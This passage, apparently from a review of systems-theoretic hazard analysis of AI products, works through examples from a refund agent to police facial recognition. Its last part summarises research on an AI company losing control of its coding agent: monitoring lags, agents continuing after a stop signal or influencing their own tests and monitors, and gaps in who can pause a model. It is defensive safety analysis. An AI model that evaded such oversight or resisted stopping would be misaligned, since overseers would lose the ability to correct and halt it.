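The last of these would prevent the whole scenario and is close to what Besanson (2026) recommends in *SARC*, a proposed architecture for controlling AI agents while they run. Besanson treats human review as a queue and compares the average wait with the time in which someone can still undo the action. If the wait is longer, review is too slow to count as oversight. In Besanson's example, a purchase order of 50,000 euros or more waits for a procurement manager, and the system refuses it if no answer comes within 600 seconds. The shop's payment hold instead lets the refund through if no answer comes in time. Besanson argues that a default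 of this kind turns human review into an empty step under load. That slightly exaggerates the shop's problem if the reviewer's decisions arrive in time, since 30 refunds an hour still get a proper check. It is almost exactly right if the reviewer works from the oldest refund and the clocks keep running.

Holding refunds also harms customers. With one reviewer, 560 flagged refunds would be waiting at the end of the first day, 448 of them owed to honest customers. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), which also models human review of AI decisions as a queue, includes a cost of delay that can grow faster than the queue, to account for effects such as broken service agreements and customers leaving. The shop's STPA leaves out the harm from delay because the only loss it lists is money paid out wrongly. If the shop added "customers do not get money they are owed" to its losses, most of the dashes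 in the table would become unsafe control actions, starting with an agent that withholds a correct payment.

### "Upgrade approved without feedback on the review queue"

The manager approves the upgrade after reading a test report, which correctly shows that the agent handles the new branches as accurately as the old ones. The manager also believes that the reviewer checks everything the filter flags. This was true at 200 refunds an hour, when the reviewer was busy only a third of the time and no backlog lasted long enough for anyone to mention it. So the manager's process model includes a safeguard that will stop working properly at the new volume, and no feedback exists that could correct the model.

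The daily report makes the problem worse after the upgrade. The reviewer used to reject two refunds an hour, but now checks three times as many and rejects six. A manager who sees rejections triple could easily conclude that the review is catching more fraud, while another 14 wrong refunds an hour go out unreviewed.

The constraints apply to the manager and to whoever designs the report. The manager must not approve a volume the reviewers cannot handle. The report must show how long flagged refunds have been waiting. If the wait approaches an hour, the manager must slow or pause the agent within a set time. Pausing the agent must also stop the timers on refunds already on hold, or up to 100 of them could still go out after the agent has stopped.

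Reid and colleagues recommend much the same for AI agents in general. They want organisations to set a maximum workload for each reviewer and to track measures such as the age of the queue, the time spent per case and the share of decisions that reviewers overturn. When the load exceeds the limit, the organisation should slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers.

Measuring the queue may not be enough, because reviewers can shorten it by checking less carefully. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that this can be rational. Every minute spent on one case delays all the others, so as the queue grows, a reviewer who wants to keep total costs down will wave through more of the cases that look harmless and spend less time on the rest. This theoretical result does not show how real reviewers behave, but it suggests that the assumption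 that every error rate stays the same is optimistic. A reviewer who spent 36 seconds on each refund could clear all 100 an hour, and the manager would see no backlog. Reid and colleagues suggest detecting this by slipping known errors into the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

### The breaking point at 600 refunds an hour

From the STPA, the shop knows what can go wrong and who could prevent it, but not at what volume the trouble starts. Leveson and Thomas write that a control structure "is not an executable model", so the analyst can't run it at different volumes to see what happens. When a constraint needs a number, their examples leave it open, as in "within TBD seconds" (to be determined).

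A reverse stress test can supply the number if the analyst treats volume as a variable. Let $V$ be the number of refunds an hour. The reviewer keeps up as long as

$$0.05\,V \le 30, \quad \text{so} \quad V \le 600.$$

Above 600, the shop loses $3V - 1800$ euros an hour on unreviewed refunds, and each extra hundred refunds adds 300 euros to that loss. The manager can also use the formula to compare remedies. A second reviewer moves the breaking point to 1,200, and four reviewers move it to 2,400, which would cover the upgrade. A filter that flagged twice as many refunds would halve the breaking point. Extending the hold from one hour to a day would not change the breaking point, because it would only delay when the unreviewed refunds start to go out.

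The limit of 600 applies to averages, and refunds do not arrive evenly. Bartolucci and Vivo use a standard formula from queueing theory for the average wait when cases arrive at random:

$$W = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \cdot \frac{1+c^2}{2} \cdot s$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of the reviewer's time spent on checks, $s$ is the average length of a check, and $c$ is the standard deviation of that length divided by its average. With two-minute checks and $c = 1$, the average wait is one minute at 200 refunds an hour, ten minutes at 500 and 58 minutes at 580. The formula assumes that every refund stays in the queue until someone checks it. So in busy spells some refunds would go through unchecked well before the volume reached 600, and a careful manager would set the limit lower, perhaps at 500. The version for several reviewers, which Besanson uses, gives an average wait of about two minutes with four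 reviewers and 2,000 refunds an hour.

### Would a component-based search include volume?

A component-based reverse stress test could also find a tenfold rise in the reviewer's work, since that is a shock to the reviewer. Someone who stress-tests banks for a living might think of it first.

Fault trees can include it too. Stamatelatos and colleagues distinguish a failure from a *fault*, which is any undesired state of a component, whatever its cause. Their example is a drawbridge that opens at the wrong moment because the attendant told it to. The bridge has not failed, since it is supposed to open on command, but its opening still belongs in the tree. They also have a category for components that break down under conditions they were not designed for, such as a tank under too much pressure. A reviewer with 100 refunds an hour fits that description fairly well. The analyst could also show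 the threshold in the tree, using a gate that lets an event through only when a condition holds. In the handbook's example, a rubber seal fails in the cold only if the temperature is below a critical value. In the shop's tree, a flagged refund would go out unreviewed only if more than 30 an hour were arriving.

But the analyst has to think of drawing it. Stamatelatos and colleagues describe a fault tree as a snapshot of a system at a given time, with assumed inputs, and say it covers only the faults the analyst considers realistic. At 200 refunds an hour, the analyst would not have considered an overworked reviewer realistic. They add that analysts have often left out whole categories of fault by accident, for example by assuming that every component works under the conditions it was designed for.

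STPA, in turn, can miss combinations of failures. Its table lists an agent paying a wrong refund and a filter failing to hold one in separate rows, and no step requires the analyst to work out every combination that would be enough to cause the loss. A good analyst may still notice, when writing the scenarios, that the two programs share a language model. Fault tree analysis produces the pair automatically once both failures are in the tree. If the shop has error rates for each component, it can also estimate how likely each combination is and decide which to deal with first.

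### What each model lets in

Only STPA led to the overloaded reviewer, because its control structure included decisions and their timing, including the manager's decision to approve the upgrade, while the reverse stress test's component list covered only four parts and their failures. The direction of the search does not explain the difference, since both methods started from the same loss and worked backwards.

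An engineer could have found the problem by working forwards with simple arithmetic, provided they thought to vary the volume of refunds. Ten times as many refunds means ten times as many flagged refunds, and one reviewer can't check 100 an hour. Even a thorough backward search will miss the problem if it treats volume as fixed.

The example is also a little unfair, because it was easy to choose the five control actions with the answer already in mind. An analyst who thinks of the system as software might have left the manager out of the control structure, and the table would then have omitted the approval of the upgrade. It would still have included the late rejections, which might have led the analyst to the backlog. An analyst who added "workload" to the list of components would have found the backlog without STPA. STPA contributes a standard question about timing for every control action,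 so the analyst has to consider late rejections even if nobody has mentioned a queue.

The shop can use the methods together. The STPA produces the constraint that the manager must not approve more than a certain number of refunds an hour for each reviewer, but it doesn't set the number. The stress test sets it at 600, or 500 to be safe. The fault tree shows that even below that limit, the filter will miss a fifth of the wrong refunds.

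## What did STPA find in machine-learning products?

Companies seldom publish how their machine-learning systems work, so people who analyse real products often see much less than the analyst of the fictional refund shop, who could see every controller and every report. Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues (2023) worked mostly from public documents in *Concrete Safety for ML Problems*. They were among the first to use STPA to look for the social harms of machine-learning products. They studied two that already affected many Americans: a score for the risk that a patient will abuse prescription drugs, and facial recognition in police investigations.

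### Scoring patients for drug abuse

Every American state has a programme that monitors prescriptions for drugs such as opioids. Jatho and colleagues found 27 programmes, including the District of Columbia's, that use machine learning to give each patient a risk score. Doctors and pharmacists consult the score before they write or fill a prescription. Many of the programmes use a score from the same supplier.

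The team consisted of five machine-learning researchers, a sociologist and an STPA expert. They had no access to the score or its data, so they reconstructed the system from user manuals, pharmacy procedures, state law and earlier research that had rebuilt similar models. They began with about 30 losses, merged these into five groups, and listed 11 hazards. They analysed two of the seven main loops in their control structure, one in which the score influences a patient's care and one in which the developers choose the data and decide what the model should optimise. They identified 13 unsafe control actions in these two loops.

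The team changed one of the four types of UCA, asking whether an action is too weak or too strong instead of whether it stops too soon or lasts too long. This suits a score, which can easily be too high or too low. Leveson and Thomas already put actions of the wrong strength under "given", so the change serves as a reminder but covers no new dangers. It may also miss problems of duration, such as a high score that stays on a patient's record long after the reason for it has gone.

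The main finding was that the states and the score's developers had different aims. The states wanted less addiction and fewer overdoses, but according to Jatho and colleagues, the developers had optimised the score to reduce drug diversion, meaning the illegal distribution, abuse or other unintended use of prescription drugs. The team thought that reducing diversion could increase deaths, because a patient whom doctors turn away may buy drugs illegally, with nobody to check the dose. As states adopted the programmes, diversion and opioid prescribing fell while overdose deaths rose. This is consistent with the team's fear but doesn't prove it, since deaths could have risen for other reasons, such as stronger drugs on the illegal market.

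Jatho and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers had already found the mismatch. They argue that STPA revealed it in the first steps of the analysis, while the earlier researchers needed substantial work to find it. But the team was relying on earlier research into these scores, and anyone who has read about a mismatch can find it quickly with any method. The team also had to infer what the score optimises. State manuals describe its key variables as "predictive of unintentional overdose death", so the gap between the aim and the target may be narrower than the team believed.

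Analysing the control loops revealed a less obvious danger. The combined scores of a doctor's patients put pressure on the doctor, because someone with many high-scoring patients may look like a careless prescriber. The doctor therefore has a reason to refuse opioids to a patient in pain, even when they are the best treatment. The patient could go untreated even if the score were accurate and the doctor obeyed every rule. This is an interaction failure, which a test of the model's accuracy would not reveal.

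Jatho and colleagues also used error rates from earlier research by Kilby, who had studied models built on similar data. Of the 1% of patients with the highest scores, only 11% were people the score was meant to identify, and they made up 37% of all such people. Out of 100,000 patients, the top 1% would include about 110 who needed help and 890 who did not, and it would miss roughly 187 others who needed help. The team used STPA to trace what a wrong score can lead to, such as a doctor dropping a patient.

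Most of the 13 entries in the UCA tables consist only of hazard numbers. Under "define objective function", for example, the team linked the action to nearly every hazard on the list but did not give the context that a UCA requires. The team did not report checking its findings against what later happened to patients.

### Police facial recognition

Four machine-learning researchers and an STPA expert based the second analysis on patents, company descriptions, legal requirements and government testimony. At the time, American police had no standard national guidance on the technology. In some agencies trained teams verified the matches, while in others a lone investigator used the system with little or no training.

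The team separated losses to individuals, such as losing a job after a wrongful arrest, from losses to society, such as wrongful convictions. They found 21 hazards and 32 UCAs. Their control structure covered both operation and development, but they concentrated on development. They treated the developers as the controller and three phases of their work as controlled processes: framing the problem and choosing data, designing the model, and monitoring it after release.

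Decisions made during development then become control actions, and the entries are more specific than those for the drug score:

| Developers' action | When it is hazardous |
|---|---|
| Define success | The measures ignore social harm, so investigators trust the matches too much |
| Update the photo database | Too seldom, and faces age and new adults are missing. Too often, and more mislabelled photos get in |
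| Set the threshold for performance alerts | Too low, and staff tire of the alarms. Too high, and nobody acts |

The second row resembles the fire on the moving train because both updating and not updating can be hazardous. Here the developers can resolve the conflict by choosing a sensible interval between updates and checking new photos.

In one loss scenario, the system matches a photograph to somebody who only looks like the culprit, an unsuspecting witness confirms the match, and the police arrest the wrong person. Jatho and colleagues write that their analysis yields such scenarios "mechanically", which is hard to accept because the UCA tables cover only the developers. The team did not apply step 3 to the later decisions of the investigator who relies on the match, the witness who confirms it or the judge who signs the warrant.

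The team also warned that even a low error rate affects many people at scale. A system with 99.9% accuracy would misidentify about 5,400 people if it checked each of New York City's roughly 5.4 million adults once. As in the refund shop, simple multiplication is enough to show the problem. The team did not compare its list of hazards with real cases of wrongful arrest.

### A sepsis alert, an insulin dose and a storyboard

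Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) had better access for *From Silos to Systems* because they picked three products whose developers or users were willing to talk to them. They applied STPA to each product and used the experience to write a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), which they have since revised. Rismani led the analyses and the others commented. Each product had three system boundaries, each with its own control diagram, for a total of nine diagrams.

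They sorted the losses into three kinds:

| Product | Safety-critical | Performance-related | Sociotechnical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | Death or injury of an infant | Time, the doctor's reputation | Privacy |
| Insulin dosing | Death or injury of a patient | Efficiency, money | Quality of life |
| Storyboarding | None | Efficiency, quality, reputation | Creativity, diversity, accessibility |

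**The sepsis alert.** Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and premature babies are especially vulnerable. The early signs resemble those of other conditions, and the disease may be well advanced by the time a blood test is positive. Doctors therefore often prescribe antibiotics on suspicion, although these can harm babies who don't need them. A Dutch hospital was developing a model to warn doctors before they would have suspected sepsis themselves. The model used linear regression, one of the simplest forms of machine learning, which combines measurements into a weighted sum.

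One of the hazards was in the training data. Some entries in a baby's record exist only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. A model that learns from these entries may look accurate in testing, but on the ward it would detect the doctor's suspicion, so it could not warn anyone earlier. Data scientists call this problem "label leakage" and often look for it, so the developers might have known about it already. STPA linked the leakage to a late diagnosis and the death of a child.

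Rismani and colleagues drew two versions of the control structure for the software's use on the ward. In one, doctors may ignore the alert, so it is feedback and the doctor is at the top of the diagram. In the other, the hospital requires doctors to act on the alert, so it is a control action and the software is above the doctor. The analyst then has to ask when alerts would be dangerous, such as when they are false, late, or so frequent that doctors stop paying attention. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, an analysis of diagnostic software, also allows either the clinician or the software to be the controller.

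The second diagram may not uncover many new dangers, since step 4 covers late or missing feedback anyway. But it shows that the hospital can't rely on the doctor's judgement to catch false alarms if it has told the doctor to obey them. Rismani and colleagues left the nurses and parents out of both diagrams to keep them simple, so the analysis could easily miss a problem like the empty nurses' station.

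**Insulin dosing.** Researchers in Canada were using *reinforcement learning* to set doses for an artificial pancreas, a device that measures a diabetic patient's glucose and injects insulin. In reinforcement learning, software tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually shifts toward actions that earn more. The researchers hoped to tailor doses to each patient, because clinical trials often exclude people with other illnesses and people from minority groups.

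Rismani worked on this case with two reinforcement-learning researchers over several months. They identified 17 UCAs within the device, all of which led to a dose that was too large or too small. Several of their seven loss scenarios, such as a damaged pump or a broken glucose monitor, would fit into an ordinary FMEA. Others concerned how the parts work together. For instance, the monitor might measure glucose more or less often than the rest of the system is designed for, which could mislead the learner even if the readings were correct.

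None of the unsafe control actions within the device related directly to social harm. When the analysts drew a second boundary around the design of the learner, they found that its training environment might leave out some groups of patients, who could then receive unsuitable doses. That would defeat the purpose of the project. The third boundary covered doctors and caregivers, where the dangers included a doctor prescribing the device to the wrong patient.

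**Storyboarding.** The third case was a filmmaker's use of text-to-image tools to sketch a video for a client. Rismani interviewed eight people and held a workshop with 15 participants. Companies publish little about how they prepare training data, so parts of the control structure were assumptions. The analysis produced 22 UCAs for data preparation, 16 for combining the image model with its filters, and nine for the filmmaker's use of the tool. A separate comparison of STPA with FMEA drew on the same case.

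Many of these UCAs involved two teams in the company that makes the tool. One team sets the requirements for filters that block harmful content, and the other builds the product. If the requirements team has too many reviews to finish, its requirements arrive late, and the product team launches with filters tuned for some other use. The product team may also never learn what the filter on finished images is blocking, and could then leave it so strict that artists can't get legitimate images or so lax that harmful ones get through.

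### What PHASE changes

Across the three products, Rismani and colleagues distinguished UCAs that come from a malfunction, such as a pump that releases too little insulin; from a poor design decision or misuse, such as data scientists choosing misleading variables; and from bad coordination, such as requirements that arrive after the launch. A list of technical components would probably include the pump, but an analyst working from it could easily miss the late requirements.

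PHASE follows Leveson and Thomas's usual rule by drawing boundaries around processes that developers control, such as preparing data. Developers choose the data, the measures of success and the model's general design, but have little control over what the model learns. For a general image tool, PHASE also narrows the boundary around the tool's use to something like producing one storyboard, because "use of the tool" would cover so many activities that an analyst could hardly tell which hazards anyone can control.

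Rismani and colleagues add a class of loss scenario in which a product's capabilities change after an update, retraining or a new use, while the safeguards stay the same. They consider this unique to AI, but the manager of the refund shop also relied on an outdated safeguard, and the agent there had not become more capable. Machine learning is more distinctive in that an update can change a product's behaviour in ways its developers did not intend and may not notice. Repeating the analysis after each update is sensible, although a team that releases updates every few weeks may struggle to keep up.

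Rismani compared the hazards with published research and asked experts about them, and the group tried the guideline out on graduate students. These checks can catch implausible entries, but they can't show whether the list predicts real harm. Two of the products had not yet affected any patients, because the insulin learner was still a research project and the hospital ran the sepsis model in "shadow mode", where doctors did not use its predictions. Shadow mode could eventually show how often the model is right, but not how doctors respond to it. People were already using image generators, so the group could have compared those hazards with real complaints, but it did not report doing so.

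### Inside the model

In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) tried to extend the control structure into the model. They reviewed 31 papers from 2015 to 2023 that applied STPA to learning systems, most often autonomous vehicles. Only two covered a system's development as well as its operation, and none analysed a component's internals. Their own method, DeepSTPA, covers development, operation and the internals of components.

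In a DeepSTPA diagram, one direction follows the stages of the learning lifecycle: preparing the data, training the model, evaluating it and deploying it. The other goes deeper into the model, down to the layers of its neural network, each of which transforms the output of the layer before. Qi and colleagues used it on an emergency braking system trained by reinforcement learning, and listed UCAs at several levels:

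| Level | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Development | The developer leaves a goal out of the reward |
| Development | The developer chooses the wrong training settings |
| Whole component | The braking system does not give the correct signal |
| Layer | A layer that extracts features from its input lets too little information through |
| Layer | The network's estimate of future reward differs from the true value |

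An ordinary STPA of a car on the road would find the third entry, but the first two show why it helps to include development. Someone who writes a reward is a controller with beliefs about what the reward will encourage, so the analyst can ask what feedback would correct those beliefs. Leveson and Thomas's rules allow an analyst to include developers in the diagram, as Jatho and colleagues did. Qi and colleagues maintain that the original method cannot find UCAs made during development, which is true when the diagram covers only operation.

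The entries for individual layers are less convincing. The layer that lets too little information through is a problem of design, since engineers choose how large a patch of the input it examines at once and how far it moves between patches. They can look up these settings without understanding anything the network has learned. The last entry does concern what the network has learned, and it shows how little an analyst can do with that. The braking system picks its action by the rule

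$$a^* = \arg\max_a \hat{Q}(s,a),$$

where $\hat{Q}(s,a)$ is the network's estimate of the total future reward if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$. Suppose the true values are 10 for braking and 8 for driving on. If the network estimates 15 and 13, both numbers are badly wrong, but the car still brakes. If it estimates 9 and 9.5, the numbers are much closer to the truth, and the car drives on. An error in the estimate is therefore dangerous only where it reverses the order of the actions.

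A proper UCA would have to specify the traffic situations in which that happens. The diagram of the layers doesn't help identify them, because nobody can read them off the network's weights. An engineer would have to test the whole system in many situations or have another way to interpret the network. Qi and colleagues derive remedies such as more varied training data and replaying past experience during training, but these are standard techniques that an engineer could have listed without the analysis.

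Qi and colleagues rated both DeepSTPA and ordinary STPA themselves. They judged that STPA identifies hazards "partially" and DeepSTPA "comprehensively", but that DeepSTPA takes more time and is more difficult. A longer list of control actions will almost always produce a longer list of dangers, so their rating doesn't show that the extra dangers matter. They did not test the findings on a car or compare them with accidents.

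### Driving on the motorway

Applying STPA to the inside of a model works better when engineers have built the model from parts with known functions. In *UniSTPA*, Kou, Lyu and colleagues (2025) analysed a motorway-driving system with separate modules for perceiving the road, following the route, and predicting other traffic and planning a path. The developers train the modules together, but the connections between them are explicit. An analyst can say what a perception module should output, which is much harder to do for a single layer of a network.

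Kou and colleagues covered five stages, from gathering traffic scenes to deploying the car, and published 14 UCAs as examples, only three of which belong to deployment. The others include developers leaving out scenes of cars weaving across each other where a slip road joins the motorway, optimising for efficient cruising at the expense of safe merging, and approving paths that conflict with dense traffic. One cause of the last is an incomplete set of test scenes.

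These entries suggest an interaction worth checking. If the same team leaves merging traffic out of both the training and test scenes, the car may pass its tests without ever learning to merge well. The obvious constraint is that the people who choose the test scenes should not simply copy the training list.

Kou and colleagues picked the 14 examples to illustrate UniSTPA's wider coverage, so the examples can't show how much more it finds. They also report no test on a vehicle and no comparison with accidents. The method doesn't apply to driving systems that consist of one undivided model.

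### Flying a drone in the wind

For an undivided model, an analyst can give up on the inside and test the behaviour. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, did this with a simulated drone that had learned to deliver packages in a forest. They kept STPA's first step but replaced the usual control structure with the phases of the mission, which were taking off and navigating, avoiding obstacles, and landing. They then looked for loss scenarios by experiment. Here is how often the drone got past a single tree:

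| Wind (metres per second) | Success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

Without wind, a group of three trees also reduced success to 90%. The flight paths showed that in medium wind the drone sometimes steered too weakly and sometimes too hard. This result comes from the system's behaviour and gives an operator a limit to work with, but it answers only part of the question in step 4. Senczyszyn and colleagues could show that crashes were associated with wind and that the training had included too little wind, but not how a gust led the network to steer badly.

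STPA's distinction between a hazard and a loss was useful here. One of the team's constraints was that the drone must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. In still air the drone got past the tree every time, but it sometimes came closer than 0.25 metres, which an engineer who counted only crashes would have missed.

Senczyszyn and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the drone was safe to deploy in conditions close to its training, with wind of up to 4.5 metres per second and obstacles that do not vary in size. This conclusion is too generous, because the drone had broken their own constraint without wind and failed one flight in 20 at the upper wind limit. The samples were also small, with only 20 flights in each condition examined closely. A drone that fails one flight in ten would still complete 20 in a row about 12% of the time.

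To correct the problem, the team added training in progressively stronger wind and a penalty for coming too close to obstacles. They left the results of the retraining to future work. All the flights were simulated, so there was no check against real ones.

### Before and after the first patients

*Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* describes a hospital team's analysis that was closer to real use. Adaptive radiotherapy adjusts a cancer patient's treatment plan to a new scan taken shortly before the dose. The team consisted of four physicists, a trainee physicist and two dosimetrists (who plan radiation doses). They began the analysis before the clinic had treated anyone on the new machine and continued through the first year of treatments, using what they learned to improve it.

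This is a sensible way for the clinic to work, because staff notice things on the job that nobody thinks of in a meeting. But the same experience is not an independent test of the analysis. To find out how well STPA predicts incidents, a team would need to save a dated copy of its scenarios before the first treatment and compare it with the incidents that followed, including any the scenarios didn't cover.

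## What did STPA find in AI agents, AI companies and public-sector algorithms?

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) examines how an AI company could lose control of its coding agent despite monitoring, code review and restricted access. Outsiders can't analyse the agents that write code inside AI companies the way the radiotherapy team analysed a machine it used every day, so the paper analyses a generic company, pieced together from laws and from documents published by developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

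Loss of control here means that people can no longer reliably limit, check, undo or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

### A coding agent inside an AI company

Carlucci and colleagues list six losses, all to the company: its intellectual property, the integrity of its ethical standards and safety policies, its reputation, its revenue, its legal standing, and human control over its code and infrastructure. They concentrated on intellectual property and human control. They left out deaths and other harm to the public because they treat society as a separate stakeholder at a higher level, and they acknowledge that this appears to understate the stakes. Leaving out public harm keeps the analysis manageable, but it means an analyst can trace a scenario that harms outsiders to a loss only if the company suffers too.

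There are eight hazards:

- The agent has more permissions than its task requires.
- The company uses the agent's output without an effective independent check.
- Only automated systems filter the monitoring data before it reaches a person.
- The safeguards do not match what the model can do or how independently it works.
- The agent works on a problem beyond the range for which the company has validated it.
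- The agent acts faster than its overseers can detect a problem and step in.
- The agent influences the tests, monitoring tools or training data by which the company judges it.
- The company depends on the agent in ways that prevent a safe shutdown or a return to an earlier state.

The hazard about filtered data does not fit well with Leveson and Thomas's rule that a hazard must be a state the system never needs to enter. The company in this analysis always has automated filters between its monitors and its human reviewers, who could not read everything. Carlucci and colleagues derive a more practical constraint from the hazard, which is that people must be able to see the unfiltered data.

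The control structure has three controllers, with the company's code as the controlled process at the bottom:

| Controller | Control actions | UCAs |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security oversight | Stop the agent; replace its output with a trusted model's | 5 |
| Software engineer | Stop the agent; give it chat commands; change its permissions | 11 |
| Coding agent | Write code; run commands on the computer | 6 |

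Of the 22 unsafe control actions, nine describe an unnecessary or premature intervention, or work that the agent fails to do. For example, an engineer might stop an agent that is working normally. Carlucci and colleagues link all nine to the same two hazards, that the safeguards do not match the model and that the problem is beyond the model's validated range. Stopping a normally working agent seems unlikely to lead to either. The list of hazards probably lacks one such as "the company cannot complete necessary work", which could lead to the loss of revenue.

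The diagram also doesn't include anyone who decides which model the company deploys, such as the manager who approved the refund shop's upgrade. One hazard is that the safeguards don't match the model, but the decision to install a stronger model isn't among the seven control actions.

### A stop command that comes too late

The unsafe control action that Carlucci and colleagues discuss most closely belongs to the oversight team, which stops the agent only after it has produced harmful output. They trace it to the hazard of mismatched safeguards and give four general causes, sorted by Thomas's classes of loss scenario:

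| Class | Why the command comes too late |
|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe decision despite correct feedback | The team knows it should act, but the company's decision procedure takes too long |
| 2. Unsafe decision due to bad feedback | The warning waits in a queue, or gets lost on the way |
| 2. Unsafe decision due to bad feedback | The warning arrives among a mass of routine data |
| 4. Correct action that arrives but does not work | Automated systems have already picked up the harmful output |

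A slow decision procedure can cause the loss even if everyone follows it. In the last row, the command stops the agent as intended, but the harmful code has already moved to other systems.

According to one company's published figures, a person reviews a suspicious interaction about 30 minutes after it ends. If the agent has moved on to other work and makes one change a minute, it will have made about 30 more changes by then. A faster classifier would not help much if most of the delay comes from waiting for a person.

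Carlucci and colleagues wrote all three kinds of safety constraint for each hazard. For an agent that acts faster than its overseers can follow, the first constraint requires oversight to be fast enough for any action that affects safety. If it is not, the second requires the company to slow the agent down or hold its output until the overseers catch up. After a loss, the third requires the company to stop the agent, check everything it did while oversight lagged, and change the design before restarting it.

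However, Carlucci and colleagues linked the late stop command to excess permissions, unchecked output and mismatched safeguards, but not to the hazard of an agent that outruns its overseers. Traceability depends on the analysts drawing the right links, and an engineer who followed these from the late command would miss the constraint that addresses it most directly. The analysts also list a scenario in which the command has to pass through another controller, and link it to a stop command that never comes but not to one that comes late.

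### Two component failures out of 35

Carlucci and colleagues had a language model generate about 250 loss scenarios, covering each UCA and each of Thomas's four classes. These were too detailed for such a simple control structure, so a second instance of the model grouped them into general types, or archetypes. The paper's text gives about 30 archetypes, but its table lists 35.

Carlucci and colleagues did not count how many of the archetypes are component failures. On this reference's own strict reading, only two are: a monitoring classifier that mislabels content, and a broken technical connection between a controller and the agent. The classifier is debatable, since an occasional mistake may be within its specification, as it was for the refund shop's filter.

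The count rises to about a dozen if it includes human lapses and misbehaviour by the agent. A reviewer may stop checking because the agent has been right so often, or two teams may each assume that the other will act. The agent may continue after a stop signal in order to finish its task.

Many of the remaining archetypes, which make up about two-thirds of the total, concern design or organisation, such as a screen that does not normally show the agent's permissions, or accurate feedback that measures the wrong thing. In another, the oversight team mistakenly stops an agent that is working properly, and engineers become less willing to cooperate the next time. The proportion is this high partly because Thomas's classes require an analyst to consider what could go wrong even when feedback and commands are correct, which turns up many scenarios in which nothing has broken.

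### Four tasks without a named owner

Carlucci and colleagues had to assume much of their control structure. To see how much of it companies have described, they used Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), a technique from Fleming's thesis *Safety-driven early concept analysis and development* (2015). STECA is for systems that exist only as a written concept. The analyst identifies from the document who should control what, and with what feedback, then looks for incomplete control loops, responsibilities nobody holds, and poor coordination between controllers.

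AI companies do not publish such a concept, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one, using safety frameworks, risk reports, descriptions of released models, and legislation. The resulting model has 15 controllers and 21 control relationships. They recorded whether the documents stated each element, implied it or left it out, and raised about 50 points about completeness and consistency.

The documents describe monitoring, access controls and code review in some detail. They are much thinner on who is in charge. Four control actions have no named owner:

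- keeping the policy on the model's access to sensitive resources up to date
- assessing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of the model, and summarising it every quarter
- pausing or restricting the model, or falling back on a weaker but trusted one, when confidence in it drops
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

California law requires the quarterly summaries and the incident reports, which are due within 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent. An outsider could reasonably expect to find out who is responsible for them. Carlucci and colleagues stress that companies may have assigned all four tasks without saying so publicly.

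The documents also do not specify who sets the rules behind the safeguards. For instance, they describe a mechanism that restricts which commands the agent may run, but not who writes and revises the restrictions. Code reviewers look at one change at a time, so a long series of small exceptions could add up without anyone having to approve their combined effect.

Carlucci and colleagues also report that a named officer can expand a model's deployment, by allowing temporary use before an audit is complete, but that nobody has the authority to reduce it. Their own table weakens this finding because it gives the same officer the power to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment as part of decisions about scaling. The clearer gap is that no named person can pause a model already in use.

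Because the concept combines documents from several companies, the results do not show which company has which gap. A regulator could still turn the four tasks into questions for each company. The questions take little effort to answer, and a company that could not name the person allowed to pause its model would have found a gap.

### Drift without a failed control

Ordinary variation in people's work can add up to a loss even if every task has an owner and every control works. Analysts study this with the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), developed by the safety researcher Hollnagel. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how organisations respond to AI incidents, gives the example of a plausible but wrong output that passes through review, publication and a decision, although each step works as intended.

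A FRAM analyst describes a system as a set of activities and records what each one needs, produces and depends on. The output of one activity may be the input of another or the rule that governs it. The analyst then considers what happens when several activities are at the poor end of their acceptable range at the same time. Carlucci and colleagues used six activities: developing software with the agent, generating code, integrating it, monitoring the agent, providing the infrastructure, and setting policy. They found four patterns:

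| Pattern | What happens |
|---|---|
| Drift | Permission exceptions pile up, staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and the same reviewers receive more and more code |
| New model | The company upgrades the model overnight, but its monitoring is still tuned to the old one |
| Saturation | The agent's own code and tests gradually become the standard for judging its later work |
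| Anchoring | The reviewer reads the agent's explanation with the code, and checks whether the code matches it |

Drift is dangerous because one activity, setting policy, affects all the safeguards. Suppose code review and monitoring each miss one dangerous change in ten. If they miss changes independently, one in a hundred gets past both. But if a hurried policy has weakened both against the same kind of change, as many as one in ten could get past both. Staff who looked at only one safeguard would see the same miss rate in either case.

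The "new model" pattern resembles the class of scenario that PHASE adds for updates. It also partly fills a gap in the STPA, which had no controller responsible for choosing the model.

A growing number of permission exceptions is a component failure only if the company has assigned someone to review them. The STECA results suggest that the public documents don't assign this job to anyone.

FRAM is meant for work that analysts have observed, but Carlucci and colleagues had only descriptions of how the work should go. They also point out that the method assumes people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it does not cover an agent that deliberately works against its controls. They discarded two further patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the safeguards and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management. Reporting these rejections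 makes the method easier to trust, because it shows that an analysis can rule out a suspected problem.

None of the three analyses used operational data, and Carlucci and colleagues did not confirm that any of the hazards occur in practice. They describe their results as candidates for a company to check against its own systems, and accept that other analysts might have drawn a different control structure. To check for drift, a company could track its response time to alerts, the amount of agent-written code each reviewer receives, and the number and age of its permission exceptions. Carlucci and colleagues want companies to publish these figures in aggregate and give the full data to an auditor in confidence.

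They also argue that testing the model alone would not have produced these findings. This is true, but it is a weak argument for STPA, because model tests aren't designed to find out who reports incidents to the regulator.

### Factors behind loss of control

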